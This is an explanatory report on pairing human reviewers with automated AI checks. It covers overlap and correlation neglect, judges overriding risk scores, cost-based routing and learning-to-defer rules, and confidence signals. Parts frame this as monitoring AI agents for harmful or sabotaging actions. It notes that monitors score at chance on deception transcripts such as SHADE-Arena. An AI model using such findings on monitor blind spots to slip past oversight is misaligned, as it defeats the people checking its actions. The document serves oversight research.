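A second opinion is worth less when it rests on the same evidence as the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define informational overlap as

λ = (AI cues the human already has) / (all AI cues),

where a cue is any piece of evidence about the case. If a check relies on ten cues and the reviewer already knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6.

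When problems are rare, it matters a great deal whether reviewers make the same errors. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if the physician simply repeats the AI's verdict, it stays at 6.5%. The same arithmetic applies to harmful actions by AI agents, so a manager who treats a reviewer's agreement as independent confirmation could be badly overconfident.

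Reviewers themselves can make this mistake when they combine the AI's advice with their own judgement. Amin and colleagues model people who treat the two as independent and so count the shared cues twice, an error known as correlation neglect. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap could never do worse, on average, for having seen the advice. With correlation neglect, the expected squared error becomes

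1/T + 2λτ_A/T², with T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A,

where τ_H and τ_A are the precision of the human's and the AI's information, and τ_0 is the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher number means better information.

If τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.6, a person working alone has an error of 0.5. Advice from a weak AI system with a precision of 0.2 raises the error to 0.504. With a precision of 1, equal to the human's, the advice lowers the error to 0.467, which is lower than either achieves alone. With a precision of 1.5, the person and the AI together have an error of 0.433, but the AI alone would have 0.4. More generally, advice always helps people with correlation neglect when the overlap is below one half. When the overlap is above one half, advice harms them until the AI is precise enough. When the overlap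 is above a higher threshold (0.75 in this example), the combination never has a lower error than the better of the two alone.

Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay about the same as AI systems improve, provided the systems keep drawing on the same kinds of evidence. The overlap would change if a check gained access to new data, such as an agent's full activity logs. These claims are theoretical, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work.

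Some experimental evidence suggests that people fail to use much of the information AI gives them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how much someone could gain from a prediction or decision by using it perfectly. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible gain, compared with about 15% for the decisions of people working without AI. The decisions of people who saw the AI's predictions provided only about 30%.

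### Judges who overrule a risk score

The best field evidence on noise comes from bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

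It is hard to tell whether these overrides improved accuracy, partly because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see less misconduct than a lenient one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

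The other problem is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct that would follow from releasing everyone below that score. They repeated this for different scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. Without the near-random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

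The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate is less certain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points. The results were similar when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious ones.

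Some of the difference between judges was lasting skill. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after adjustment for statistical noise. But the better judges did not overrule the algorithm noticeably more or less often than the others, and years of experience did not predict which judges were better. An organisation choosing reviewers might likewise learn little from their experience or how often they disagree with an automated check, and might have to measure their results instead.

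To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they made good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions, so the part of their decisions that the model could not predict was mostly noise. The same comparison should work for people who review AI outputs, if there are enough verdicts to train the model and reliable labels to score both the reviewers and the model.

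Some of the noise had an identifiable cause. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' rate showed no such drop. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

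Public pressure led judges to follow algorithmic recommendations more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

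These results may be too pessimistic for reviewers who can investigate a case properly. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to get information the algorithm lacked. The 90% figure also describes the judges as a group; the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones should lose the power to overrule the algorithm.

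### Disagreement between reviewers

When several people judge the same case, a majority vote removes some of the noise, as it did for the committees on CulturalBench. A company that tests committees and then employs single reviewers will therefore overestimate how reliable its reviews will be.

Voting helps with mistakes that reviewers make at random, but it makes shared mistakes more consistent. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of being right on four-fifths of the cases and a 15% chance on the rest, which are misleading. One reviewer would be right 75% of the time and a majority of five about 80%. This mixture is made up, but its results are close to what Jain and colleagues measured for the Gemini sentences, though other mixtures would fit as well. Voting here raises accuracy on the ordinary cases from 90% to 99% and lowers it on the misleading ones from 15% to 3%. A lone reviewer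 who recognizes a misleading output is outvoted, even though that dissent is the most valuable information available if the automated check misses the same outputs.

Disagreement is a weak sign that a verdict is unreliable. Shi and colleagues found that agreement within a committee separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Sonnet's stated confidence in its own answers did better, at 0.73. A unanimous committee of three is therefore only modest evidence that the answer is right.

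The rule for ties can also affect the result. Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "inaccurate", which raises people's scores on false sentences and lowers them on true ones. If a study reports individual verdicts as well as the vote, readers can see how much the result depends on such choices.

### What the tests need

All of these methods need outcomes or reference labels that don't just repeat the reviewers' opinions. Hospitals can record deaths and readmissions, but for many AI outputs the only label is another person's judgement. If labellers and reviewers share a misconception, it will look like expertise in a swap test. Shi and colleagues found that many candidate datasets for their study lacked reliable reference answers, and they often had to reject datasets labelled by unvalidated AI judges.

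Reviews can also change or hide the outcome. If a reviewer blocks an agent's action, nobody sees what the action would have done, just as nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done on release. Assigning cases to reviewers at random would allow comparisons like the one between judges, with little extra work. But that study had about 600 cases per judge, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. An AI company might reasonably refuse to let any reviewer approve nearly every suspicious action.

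The swap test and the grouping method also need enough similar cases. Even with nine simple items per patient, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 combinations, most with only a handful of people. Transcripts of AI agents are long, and hardly any two are alike. Researchers can pair them by the check's score or by similarity, but loose matches may differ in ways the check could have detected, and researchers can then mistake those differences for human expertise.

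Rare harms make the shortage worse. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, only about one random pair in 500 contains exactly one harmful action. Collecting 23 such pairs, the number that settled the hospital test, would take about 23,000 reviews, even if the reviewer gave the two actions in each of those pairs different verdicts. Among actions that a check has flagged, one in twelve might be harmful, as in the earlier example of an agent's 10,000 actions. About 300 reviews could then be enough, but they would show only whether people add information about flagged actions, not about harmful ones the check missed.

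## Rules for sending a case to a person

An organisation that knows how accurate its check and its reviewers are on different kinds of case can work out which cases people should see. If the automated verdict stands, the organisation bears the expected loss from that verdict's possible errors. If a reviewer decides instead, it bears the expected loss from the reviewer's possible errors plus the price of the review. A review is therefore worthwhile when

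L_A(x) − L_H(x) > c,

where L_A(x) is the expected loss under the automated verdict, L_H(x) is the expected loss under the human verdict, and c is the price of a review in the same units. The left-hand side is the expected gain from reviewing the case.

If every wrong verdict costs the same amount, W, the rule depends only on accuracy:

H(x) − A(x) > c / W,

where H(x) and A(x) are the chances that the human and the automated verdicts are right. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $50 and a review costs $4. People then have to be more than 8 percentage points more accurate than the check before a review pays for itself. Within a group of similar cases, H(x) − A(x) is simply the opportunity minus the override risk.

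Here x is everything the organisation knows about a case before anyone reads it, such as the type of task and the check's verdict and confidence. H(x) and A(x) are therefore averages over cases that look alike at that stage. A reviewer may do very well on some of these cases and badly on others, but no rule can use a difference that only appears once someone has read the case.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

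Accuracy treats a missed sabotage attempt and an unnecessary alarm as equally bad, and few organisations would. Let p be the probability that a case is bad, M the cost of missing a bad case and F the cost of flagging a good one. Suppose reviewers miss a share m of the bad cases and wrongly flag a share f of the good ones. If the check passed the case, leaving it alone costs pM on average, and the reviewer's verdict costs pmM + (1 − p)fF. The difference is

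gain from reviewing a passed case = p(1 − m)M − (1 − p)fF.

The same reasoning for a case that the check flagged gives

gain from reviewing a flagged case = (1 − p)(1 − f)F − pmM.

Suppose that when an agent acts, missing a harmful action counts as a loss of 1,000, a false alarm as 10 and a review as 5. Reviewers miss 30% of harmful actions and flag 5% of harmless ones. If the automated check passes an action that has a 2% chance of being harmful, a review reduces the expected loss from misses by 14 and adds about 0.5 from false alarms. The gain is about 13.5, well above the 5 for the review. A rule based on accuracy would never send this action to a person, because the check's verdict has a 98% chance of being right and the reviewer's only 94.5%. With these losses, a review is worthwhile for any passed action with more than about a 0.8% chance of harm.

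Having people review flagged actions, by contrast, can cost more than it saves. Suppose that one flagged action in twelve is harmful, as in the earlier example of an agent's 10,000 actions. Letting a reviewer release flagged actions saves 8.7 per action in false alarms but costs 25 in harmful actions released by mistake, so the organisation does better to leave them blocked. If a false alarm costs 100 instead of 10, perhaps because a blocked agent holds up a day's work, the saving rises to 87 and the review is worthwhile. Whether human review of flagged actions helps therefore depends on the costs and on how often reviewers release something they shouldn't.

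### A fixed number of reviews

Most organisations have a fixed number of reviewer hours. To gain the most from them, they should estimate the gain from reviewing each case, rank the cases by that estimate, and review from the top until the hours run out. Suppose a plan reviews a case with a gain of 2 and skips one with a gain of 5. Swapping the two would raise the total gain by 3 without adding a review, so the plan can't be the best one. If reviews differ in length, the ranking should use gain per minute. A three-minute review with a gain of 6 (2 per minute) then ranks above a ten-minute review with a gain of 10 (1 per minute).

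The gain from reviewing the last case that fits into the budget is called the shadow price of a review. It is roughly what one more review would be worth. If it is higher than the cost of the extra reviewer time, the organisation has too few reviewers.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved a general rule for dividing cases among any number of people and AI systems that each handle a fixed share. Each has its own penalty, called a shadow price, and every case goes to whichever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that penalty. With one person and one system, the rule reduces to a single cut-off on the difference in their expected accuracy. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* also finds that a cut-off rule is the best policy for a given model and share of human review.

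Wu and colleagues fix the share of cases a person must take, whereas an ordinary budget only sets a maximum. If the share is 20%, the person gets 20% of the cases even if the automated check would do better on half of those. With a maximum, an organisation should stop sending cases to the person when the expected gain reaches zero and use the remaining hours for something else.

### Ranking by uncertainty and ranking by gain

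A simpler policy sends people the cases on which the check is least confident. This needs no data about the reviewers, but it can waste their time. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases and 200 reviews, and the cases fall into three groups:

| Cases | Check right | People right | Gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55% | 52% | −3 points |
| 200 | 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| 500 | 97% | 93% | −4 points |

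The check alone gets 165 + 150 + 485 = 800 cases right, or 80.0%. Reviewing the least certain cases first uses all 200 reviews on the top row, where people do slightly worse than the check. This results in six fewer correct verdicts and lowers accuracy to 79.4%. Ranking by gain sends people the 200 cases in the middle row, which adds 30 correct verdicts and raises accuracy to 83.0%.

Choosing 200 cases at random would have left accuracy at about 80.0%, so the uncertainty rule does worse than random selection here. A larger budget would eventually make the rule useful, but the organisation would need 360 reviews just to match the accuracy of the check alone.

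The top row shows cases that are hard for everyone. Attune, the task of guessing which of two replies a user preferred, is close to this, since both Sonnet and people scored near chance. The two rankings agree if reviewers are equally accurate on every case, or if their accuracy falls more slowly than the check's as cases get harder. An organisation can only find out whether either is true by measuring its reviewers' accuracy.

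In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued that deciding which cases to automate requires estimating both human and algorithmic error for each case. They tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. The algorithm decided whether each patient needed to see a specialist, and the reference label was a grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion.

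Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, even though doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the images. Some of this improvement came from having more than one doctor review an image. If the algorithm takes half the images, two doctors can look at each of the others for the same total effort, and Raghu and colleagues counted that benefit.

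The images were ranked using two small networks, one trained to predict the algorithm's errors and the other to predict the doctors'. The training data had no direct measure of human error, so the second network predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other. Ranking by the difference between the two predictions worked better than ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty, which also beat both full automation and spreading the doctors evenly over all the images. Ranking by the true error rates, which no real system could know in advance, worked much better still.

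Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who regards an algorithm's error as several times worse than a doctor's. Such a planner could still automate some cases, because the algorithm made no errors on the 35% of images about which it was most certain. Ranking by predicted gain extended this error-free group to 44%. On a second set of images with noisier labels, predicted gain was no better than uncertainty at finding such a group, partly because one of three training runs went wrong early in the ranking. A group with no observed errors may also have a true error rate above zero. No errors in 700 images, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%.

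### Routing the Gemini sentences

Jain and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's assistant, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The check was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each one, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and rated every claim. A sentence passed only if all its claims did.

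The check's confidence was the level of agreement among its 50 runs per sentence, of which about 33 on average were usable. Since it only ever answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", confidence ran from 0.5, an even split, to 1. (Other ways of estimating confidence exist, and some may work better.)

Meanwhile 475 people, recruited for general competence and not for skill in fact-checking, rated the sentences without AI help. Jain and colleagues then worked out what would have happened at each possible cut-off if the check's verdict had counted above it and the people's majority vote below it. They settled on 0.62, which sent 280 sentences to people. The improvement over the whole set is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their lead over the check on those sentences:

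(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this rise, from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012).

The rule used only the check's uncertainty. It worked because people's accuracy fell less than the check's on sentences that were difficult for the check, so the check was uncertain in roughly the same cases where human review helped. With a somewhat higher cut-off, up to 0.74, the combination still did better than the check alone, but there was no further benefit. The check was probably at least as good as people on the extra sentences sent to them.

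Some of the gain may still come from a lucky choice of cut-off, because the researchers chose it on the same data they used to measure accuracy. They acknowledge this limitation. The usual remedy is to choose the cut-off on one part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest.

In a later round, the same pool of people, by then more practised, rated the sentences again, and the old cut-off of 0.62 gave an accuracy of 90.3%. So the result did not depend on one lucky set of human ratings. But the sentences and the automated verdicts had not changed, and the cut-off might do less well on new sentences or with a different model.

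In the later round, with a single reviewer for each of the 280 sentences, overall accuracy was 89.7%, or about 38 more correct verdicts than the check alone. Taking the majority of about 3.6 ratings per sentence required about 730 more ratings and added only about 12 correct verdicts. The first ratings therefore added one correct verdict for about every 7 ratings, while the additional ratings added one for about every 60. A budget rule should treat a second opinion as a separate review, usually with a smaller gain. Second opinions may still have been the best use of any spare time in this dataset, since people were likely to beat the check on few of the other sentences.

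### Training a system to defer

In all these examples, the check already exists when the rule is written. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, trains the check and the rule together. Mozannar and Sontag start from the error rate of the whole system, which is the share of cases that the software keeps and gets wrong plus the share that it defers and the expert gets wrong. An organisation can add a penalty for each deferral. Without a penalty, the best policy is the expected-gain rule with c set to zero, which defers whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label.

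Software can't easily learn by minimising that error rate directly, because a small change to its settings usually changes no verdicts and so gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replaced it with a smoother measure. They add "defer" to the list of possible labels, and the network divides a total of 100% among all the options. For each training case, the loss is

−log q(correct label) − [expert right] × log q(defer),

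where q is the share that the network gives to an option, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the network can reduce its loss only by giving a larger share to the correct label. When the expert was right, it also gains from giving a larger share to "defer".

Suppose that for some type of case the most likely label has a probability of 70% and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 0.7/1.8, or 39%, and "defer" 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so the network defers to the expert, who is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the best policy in general, provided there is enough data and the network is flexible enough.

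A simpler alternative is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the expert is right, then compare their confidence. Training everything together can do better because the software doesn't have to handle every case well. If an expert handles one type of case perfectly, a small model can specialize in the others. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* makes the related point that a model trained to decide every case may not be the best one when people will decide some of them.

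In 200 simulated problems with very simple models, Mozannar and Sontag's method was on average 6.4 points more accurate than comparing confidence, but only when they set it to ignore the cases the expert got right. Otherwise the two methods performed about equally. On an image-recognition task with 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% and comparing confidence reached 62.3%. With the full set of 50,000 images the advantage was about one point, and on a hate-speech detection task it was half a point at most. Joint training seems to help mainly when data or model capacity is limited, so it may add less for a large language model used as a check. Many organisations also use models they can't retrain.

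The accuracy of the whole system doesn't show which people its errors harm. In the hate-speech experiment, the software's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated expert, the difference was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing confidence, the difference rose to 44.9 points, about twice that of the software alone. Their own method did not do significantly better on this measure. An organisation concerned about such disparities has to measure them after routing, because it can't infer them from the separate error rates of the people and the software.

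### Data for learning to defer

To learn when to defer, software needs training cases that each come with a correct label and an expert's verdict. It needs only whether the expert was right, not which wrong answer the expert gave. Mozannar and Sontag used this to reduce the number of expert verdicts required. They simulated an average annotator's answers to 5,000 images, trained a model to predict the annotator's mistakes, and used its predictions in place of verdicts on 50,000 other images. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone and 95.1% for a method that compares confidence. The software kept about half of the images and got 99.2% of those right.

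The expert verdicts have to cover cases that the automated check will later decide by itself. If a company records these verdicts only when the check is unsure, it can't tell whether people would have done better on the cases where the check was confident. Each group of cases also has to be large enough to compare people with the check. Suppose that in one group people are right and the check is wrong on 20% of cases, and the reverse is true on 10%. Using people would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, but an estimate based on 100 cases would typically be off by about 5 points and could easily be off by 10. With 400 cases, the typical error falls to less than 3 points. Dividing the caseload into many small groups therefore makes it easy to mistake luck for a difference in skill.

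Later work extended the method to several experts, who may be people, models or both. In many of these systems, the organisation first trains or buys a model, then trains a separate router to choose between that model and the other experts. This suits checks that nobody wants to retrain. Some of the theory also needed correcting. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that loss functions derived from Mozannar and Sontag's don't guarantee that training will find an error-free division of the work, even when the chosen type of model is capable of one.

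Having every expert judge every training case is expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that asks at most one expert about each case. It keeps a list of routing rules that are still consistent with the evidence and picks an expert at random. The more those rules differ on how suitable the expert is for the case, the more likely the algorithm is to request the expert's verdict. It gives more weight to verdicts it was unlikely to request, so that the selection doesn't distort the results. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the expert verdicts. The theoretical guarantee assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, which was far from true of the people and models in Shi and colleagues' study.

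Wu and colleagues' method estimates each agent's accuracy from the cases it has already assigned, and subtracts a penalty that grows when an agent has received more than its share. It made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads on all of their datasets, one of which paired a human annotator with an image-recognition network. However, random assignment is easy to beat, and the combination was not always better than the best agent alone. The method also receives the correct answer straight after each verdict, whereas an error in an AI output may not be discovered for months.

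Some recent systems account for changes in the reviewers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, make the deferral rule depend on the expert's recent accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the rule depend on how much work the person has already done, and sets a minimum and maximum workload.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

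Following whichever of the reviewer and the check is more confident would take much less work, but it can be less accurate than relying on either one alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for decisions with two possible answers, where each agent, human or AI, gives a probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a verdict. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent. Even by this low standard, the only reliable rules are those that essentially always follow the same agent.

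A small example shows how "follow the more confident" can fail. Consider 17 cases, of which three are harmful:

| Cases | Person's probability of harm | Check's probability of harm | Person | Check | More confident of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 harmful | 60% | 20% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 harmless | 60% | 0% | wrong | right | right |
| 12 harmless | 0% | 20% | right | right | right |

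The person and the check are both calibrated. The person assigns five cases a 60% chance of harm, and three of them are harmful. The check assigns 15 cases a 20% chance of harm, and the same three are harmful. For those three, the check assigns an 80% chance to no harm, which is higher than the 60% chance the person assigns to harm, so the rule follows the check and misses all three. The rule therefore makes three errors, as many as the check and one more than the person, who flags two harmless cases.

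If we add 17 more cases in which the person and the check swap roles, each makes five errors over all 34 cases. Following whichever is more confident produces six errors, so the rule is now worse than either alone.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule doesn't always follow a particular agent, it must contradict that agent at some set of stated probabilities. Peng and colleagues use those probabilities to construct a situation in which the rule is less accurate than that agent and no more accurate than the others. They construct one such situation for each agent and mix them in equal parts. In the mixture, the rule is less accurate than every agent.

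The theorem has an exception for certainty, because a calibrated agent who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right and can safely be followed. So one safe arrangement is to let one agent decide and allow the other to overrule only when completely certain. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because an agent who is right on 95% of such cases overall may be wrong on most of those where the other agent disagrees. In practice, few people or models are calibrated well enough to justify following them whenever they claim certainty.

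The result is about the worst case and does not mean that confidence rules usually fail. It also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. If the goal is instead accurate probabilities, measured by squared error, a plain average of the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent.

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra information that make better combinations possible. One is knowledge that the agents' errors are independent, the condition that makes majority votes work. People's and models' errors overlap, so they don't meet this condition. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a critical level of correlation between human and AI errors, above which no way of combining the two verdicts beats the better one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet its conditions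 for complementarity on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors offset people's had little effect.

The other kind is data that pairs the agents' verdicts with the correct answers. In the example above, past records would show that a case is harmful whenever one agent gives 60% and the other 20%, and harmless otherwise. A rule based on those records would make no errors on the 34 cases, even though the stated probabilities are the same. Learning to defer relies on such data, and so did Jain and colleagues when they chose their cut-off by comparing the human and automated verdicts with the reference labels. An organisation that copied the figure of 0.62 for a different check and different reviewers would have no such data to support it, and the combination could be less accurate than the check or the reviewers alone.

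## Which signals predict the check's mistakes

A routing rule needs a measurable sign that the check may be wrong. Jain and colleagues used agreement among repeated runs of their check, and it worked on the Gemini sentences. Researchers have since tried many other signals on other tasks, with weaker results. A useful signal separates wrong verdicts from right ones and finds wrong verdicts that people would correct.

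### How to compute the signals

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since it only requires prompting the model to give its verdict along with a number for how likely that verdict is to be right. Some providers also reveal the probability the model assigned to the words of its verdict as it generated them, which can serve the same purpose.

Repeated sampling costs more. As in the fact-checking study, confidence is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Shi and colleagues used five runs per item and Xu and colleagues used 20. If the answers are free text, software first groups those that mean the same thing. Entropy then measures how widely the answers are scattered over the groups:

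H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs in group i. Suppose 12 of 20 runs agree. If the other eight all give the same alternative, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and if they give eight different answers it is 2.17 bits, although agreement is 60% either way. For a yes-or-no verdict there is only one alternative, so entropy and agreement rank the cases in the same order.

When a check compares two replies, software can also swap their order and test whether the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one recent model, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts after such a swap.

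Other signals require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best systems. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on past cases to predict from these activations whether the model's answer is right. Shi and colleagues' probes use the activations at the end of the answer, taken from halfway up the model's layers.

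They also trained a confidence estimator by adding a small set of new weights to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and leaving the original weights unchanged. They trained the new weights to predict whether the model's answer matched the reference label, given the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. For a Bayesian variant, they estimated a range of plausible values for such weights, drew several versions of the model from that range and measured how uncertain their combined predictions were.

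All these signals estimate whether the model is right. Another probe estimated whether a review would help by predicting, from the question and before the model had answered, whether a person would do better than the model.

Using disagreement between models as a signal requires running a second model as a check. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model acting as judge agreed with itself on 86% of repeated trials, while different models agreed with each other on only 76% of items. Comparing two models therefore flags some verdicts that repeatedly sampling one model would not. But models tend to share errors, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found only small gains from panels of models whose judgements were highly correlated.

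Finally, a router can use the content of the case instead of the check's output. Shi and colleagues did this by giving GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructions based on the patterns in Xu and colleagues' results.

### Rescaling a confidence score

Raw confidence is usually too high, and there are two standard ways to correct it using labelled cases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

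where s is the raw score and a and b are the values that best fit the labels. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the raw score rises. It can follow irregular shapes but needs more data. The usual test sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, Xu and colleagues measured an average gap of 18.2 percentage points before rescaling, 4.8 after Platt scaling and 7.7 after isotonic regression.

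Rescaling improves calibration, but it hardly changes the order of the cases. Platt scaling normally keeps the order exactly, and isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores into ties. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, the best score had an AUROC of 0.804 before rescaling, 0.804 after Platt scaling and 0.809 after isotonic regression. An organisation that reviews its 200 least certain cases would therefore review almost the same 200 with or without rescaling. Rescaling also can't rank the verdicts of a check that always reports 80% confidence, because they all stay tied.

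Calibration matters when a rule compares a reviewer's confidence with the check's, or when an organisation derives its cut-off from the costs of errors and reviews. But good calibration over a mixture of tasks can hide bad calibration on each one. Suppose a check always reports 70% confidence, and is right on 90% of factual questions and 50% of deception cases. It is perfectly calibrated over equal numbers of both, but off by 20 points on each. Shi and colleagues found a milder version of this, where rescaling on pooled data cut the overall gap to between 4 and 9 points, but the gap within single datasets stayed at 14 to 18 points.

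AUROC can mislead in the same way, because a score may have a high AUROC over a mixture of datasets just by being lower on the harder ones. A company that reviews one type of case should look at the AUROC for that type.

### Routing across many tasks

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items and the best routing rule on 69.3%, a difference of about four items. The researchers estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The result is therefore compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss. Across the human conditions they tried, routing left about 93% to 99% of items to the AI.

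They also compared 39 ways of scoring the model's confidence, including rescaled versions. On 191 items from eight datasets, the best score had an AUROC of 0.81, though some of that may come from distinguishing easy datasets from hard ones. On 306 transcripts from the three deception datasets, every score had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. The main cause was SHADE-Arena, where the model was right on only 59.4% of transcripts but remained highly confident. For 276 of the 306 transcripts, the researchers had only a combined score, not the individual runs, so the finding is better supported for stated confidence than for measures based on repeated sampling.

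Shi and colleagues tested three rules for choosing between people's judgment and a model's. The first followed whichever was more confident. The second sent an item to people when the model's confidence fell below a cut-off. The third used both confidence scores to predict whether the people and the model were each right. They tried the rules in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a signal, a rescaling method and a pairing of people with a model. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Picking rules this way overstates their accuracy, so they would probably do worse on new items.

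The signals were mediocre. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. An AUROC of 0.73 means that when a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the wrong answer has the higher confidence about a quarter of the time.

The average of −0.3 points is somewhat worse than the results for the whole set of items. When the researchers paired Sonnet with unassisted people and used agreement as the signal, accuracy over all 3,163 test items rose from 67.0% to 68.0%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. An oracle router would have reached 79.1%. On FACTS, the set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2%.

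On SafeAgentBench, however, people were right on 84.7% of the tasks and Sonnet on 78.3%. The rules kept most of Sonnet's answers and reached at most 79.3%, so giving all the tasks to people would have worked much better. This result counts as a loss in the average of −0.3 points, which compares each configuration with the better source on its own dataset, but as a small gain over Sonnet in the total over all items.

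Some of the fitted rules hardly divided the items between people and the AI. With Gemini, the rule that used both confidence scores chose the AI on every item, so it missed all 418 corrections people could have made. With Sonnet, it sent people 83 more items than always choosing the more confident source did. Those extra reviews corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

Access to the model's internals did not solve the problem. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B paired with unassisted people. The fourth column gives the result of the best of four methods on each dataset: the Bayesian variant, a linear probe, the trained confidence estimator, and the probe that predicts when people will do better.

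| Dataset | Qwen right | People right | Best trained method | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| SafeAgentBench | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| Attune | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
| Liars' Bench | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| FACTS | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| BBEH-Safety | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 83.8% |
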